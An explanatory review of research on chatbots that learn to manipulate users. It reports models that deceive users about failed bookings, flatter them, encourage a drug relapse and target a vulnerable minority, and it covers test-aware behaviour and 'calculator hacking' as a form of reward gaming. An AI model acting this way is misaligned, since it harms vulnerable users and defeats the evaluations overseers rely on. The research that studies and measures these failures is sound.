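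More recent work accepts that preferences change, but differs on what to do about it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so measuring how well a system satisfies preferences can't distinguish one that respects its users from one that has shaped them to comply. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues that judges how satisfied people are over a whole course of events instead of after each output.

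*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a problem close to lock-in. In its simulations, social norms shift suddenly, and an AI tied to a user's past values holds the user back. The paper proposes weakening the AI's influence while the user adapts and having the AI relearn the user's values faster. This could free someone whom an AI was holding to old preferences. But an AI that quickly relearned Bob's values would also adapt to him as he took up conspiracy theories, because it would track changes in his values regardless of what caused them.

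## Chatbots that manipulate for approval, and the work at OpenAI

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings, much like a recommender trained on their clicks, can score well by helping people or by influencing how they judge it. Before testing this on chatbots, Carroll tried to work out when such influence counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four concepts that earlier definitions rely on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

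### What counts as manipulation

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. One way to check for this incentive is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. For example, a post may change a user's mood, which may change what they click next. Even with the incentive, the system may never act on it, perhaps because it had too little data or training.

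Here, a system intends an effect if one can understand it as planning or reasoning about how the effect serves its objective. Intent in this sense implies nothing about consciousness. One proposed test is whether the system had other options and whether, by its own model of the world, the one it took was at least as good as the rest. This test is hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody can easily determine its model of the world.

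Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and his co-authors call the influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if they know about it but don't accept it. Harm means the person would have been better off without the influence. Judging that requires choosing a baseline, the same problem that arises in the work on changing preferences.

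The paper doesn't settle on one definition of manipulation. It treats covertness as a likely requirement, but finds problems with both requiring intent and leaving it out. If intent isn't required, a system that tries random actions during training could count as manipulative because of a single accident. Some researchers avoid judging harm by calling all intentional influence manipulation, but that would include software that picks math exercises to help students learn. Manipulation also doesn't require lies. Someone who wants to keep a friend from flying can tell them about real recent crashes.

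A system can meet all four conditions without its designers wanting it to. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation. Training them on approval then reinforces whatever wins it, such as a confident tone if that gets wrong answers past raters. In 2023 there was little direct evidence of this, and Carroll and colleagues concluded only that nobody could rule it out.

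### Training a chatbot on thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. Williams and Carroll are joint first authors. Carroll proposed the project, coordinated the team and did most of the writing, while Williams was the main contributor to the code and ran most of the experiments.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The table shows the four kinds of conversation and what the chatbot learned to do when every user was gameable, meaning that harmful or false answers could win the user's approval.

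| Conversation | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as returning to drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a reservation, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

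In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of conversations. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth and the worst-rated sixteenth, and trained the chatbot to reply more like the first group and less like the second. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can use single ratings such as a thumbs up, which companies get from their users for free.

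The chatbot learned harmful behavior without being shown harmful replies to copy. Its replies vary at random, and if one that is slightly more supportive of a bad plan gets a better rating, the next version becomes slightly more supportive too. The original chatbot showed almost no harmful behavior except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

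The booking conversations are the most plausible, because they don't depend on unusual users. Only the chatbot sees the error message, so anyone could believe a false confirmation for a while. In one example, a couple wanted a table for their anniversary. The tool returned a message that the reservation system was down, with an instruction not to give false information, but the chatbot told the couple it had booked the table.

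### Finding the vulnerable 2%

Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to reward such behavior. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with those users and appropriately with the other 98%.

An invented example shows why training favors this. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Ordinary users rate good advice 8 and harmful encouragement 3, while gameable users rate good advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90. One that encourages everyone averages 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 = 3.12. One that gives ordinary users good advice and encourages only gameable users averages 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02. This is only slightly better than giving everyone good advice, but the ratings include no penalty for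 targeting gameable users.

The chatbot could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with a "memory" describing the user's character. The researchers twice gave one trained chatbot the same message from a man who kept losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the memory described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When the memory described him as gullible, the chatbot blamed the people around him and told him to dominate them.

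Such a clear label makes the task easier than it would often be in reality. In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and the chatbot could also pick them out from subtle differences in the opening message or, when the openings didn't differ, from the user's second message. It had slightly more trouble in some of these cases.

Paid raters are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

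### Safety training, filters and benchmarks

The researchers tried to prevent the harmful behavior by mixing data from two publicly available safety datasets into the training data. This had little effect, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The versions of this filter they tried often reduced the harm, but none worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot became more likely to talk users out of booking. When one user wanted a pass for a film festival and the tool failed, the filtered chatbot didn't mention the failure. It said that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

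The filter missed much of the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice conversations. In the therapy and political ones, it caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained. Removing every clearly bad example may therefore not be enough if the slightly worse replies among the rest still get higher ratings.

Standard tests gave little warning. The table shows scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, where higher is worse.

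| Chatbot | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

A careful developer might have noticed the change in the second row. But the chatbot that targeted 2% of users looked as safe as the original, and the one with added safety data looked much safer even though it still did harm in therapy conversations. The benchmark questions didn't come from the kind of user the chatbot had learned to exploit.

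### Simulated users and real ones

The experiments involved no real users, which is the obvious objection to them. Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated users don't have to be typical, because the 2% result suggests that a model can learn to identify even a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers. They add that testing with real users would be expensive and, in conversations about addiction, probably unethical.

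The reply is good, but it assumes that real ratings carry a clear enough signal. The simulated gameable users consistently rewarded harmful encouragement, while real ones may do so only occasionally, or never rate anything. The experiment also can't show how much harm would follow, and it did not confirm what Carroll's earlier work suggests, that longer horizons make manipulation worse. The researchers tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but this was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

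Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

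OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

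This supports the concern that user ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic and that ordinary tests can miss it. It is weaker evidence for targeting, because many users noticed the change within days. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. Some of the trouble started before the update. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI's leaders were getting puzzling emails in March from people who said the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had.

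The later study *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* gives some idea of how common such conversations are. Anthropic ran an automated analysis of nearly 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300, and of leading them to act against their own values in about 1 in 6,000. These figures measure potential harm per conversation, so they don't show what share of users is gameable.

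*AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2026) also reports experimental evidence that people were less willing to take responsibility for their behavior and more convinced they were right after a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot. Fortune (2026) points out that people may appreciate a chatbot that makes them feel better about a bad choice, at least in the moment. They would give it a thumbs up in that same moment.

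According to Schneier on Security, sycophancy is a design decision by companies, not something the technology requires. Carroll's work suggests a slightly different division of responsibility, since a company can decide to train on ratings without wanting or foreseeing the manipulation that results. The 2023 paper holds designers responsible either way.

### Carroll's public warnings

Carroll presented the chatbot results in October 2024, in a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024). He compared preventing manipulation to "a dangerous kind of game of whack a mole". A developer detects and removes one form, but the incentive remains, so another form appears that may be harder to detect. He said it was unclear whether repeating this would ever lead to a good result.

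He also said that every remedy the team tried had failed, a stronger claim than the paper's finding that some filters helped. A listener asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the chatbot sometimes identified in its reasoning what made a user vulnerable, but he had not worked out an answer.

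After the GPT-4o episode, in the weeks before he joined OpenAI, he criticized the industry more directly. In The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), he said he had known about the economic incentives but hadn't expected major laboratories to adopt the practice so soon, given the clear risks. He also warned that most users of a chatbot that had gone wrong this way would see only reasonable answers, so only the company could detect the harmful conversations.

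### Replaying real conversations

At OpenAI, Carroll worked with Williams again on predicting how a model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) presents their method, deployment simulation. Carroll is the paper's corresponding author and one of its five core contributors. He has also co-written research on how well people can monitor a model's reasoning.

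The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

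Models often recognize ordinary safety tests and may behave better when they do. Simulations that replay conversations largely avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

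The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The table gives six of these forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
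|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Its forecast was the least accurate, with an actual rate 21 times the predicted one. Across the forecasts for several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT system, which they expect to be fixable.

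The paper's most prominent result is that its method correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The cases come from tracking nine kinds of prohibited content over three successive model releases, and they count only if the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Only four of the 13 predictions come from the blinded GPT-5.4 trial, and the researchers worked out the others after the fact. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right. When smaller changes are included, the paper's method got 20 of 27 right and the existing test got 16.

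The team had predicted that simulation would be more accurate than assuming each behavior's rate stays the same as for the previous model, but on average it was less accurate. Simulation did better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can tell in advance which behaviors will change that much.

The paper doesn't cite the 2025 chatbot study, so any link between the two is an interpretation. Still, the method addresses a weakness that the study exposed, which is that a benchmark may contain no vulnerable users, because a random sample of real conversations should contain some. The results so far are mixed. Emotional reliance, which includes manipulation of the user, is the category closest to the earlier work. Its real rate was three times the forecast, and the 92% figure excludes it because the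 existing test doesn't cover it.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has about a 37% chance of containing no cases. The method simulates only one reply, so it could also miss manipulation that builds up over a conversation, although early trials with more replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

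### A test for outsiders

Carroll had warned that only companies could see the harmful conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), he and Hannah Sheahan tested whether outsiders could use the same method without private data. They used five OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share.

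The estimated rates were on average within about a factor of three of the real ones, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The method did much worse on behaviors linked to using tools and carrying out long tasks, with errors about 37 times larger than for other behaviors. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of this kind of work.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in an earlier comparison made with Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, the two rankings were almost the same. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the OpenAI model that judged the replies may have favored OpenAI's models.

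The public data has a more basic limit for studying the kind of harm Carroll described to the Post, because people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. The conversations most like those in the therapy experiment may therefore be missing.
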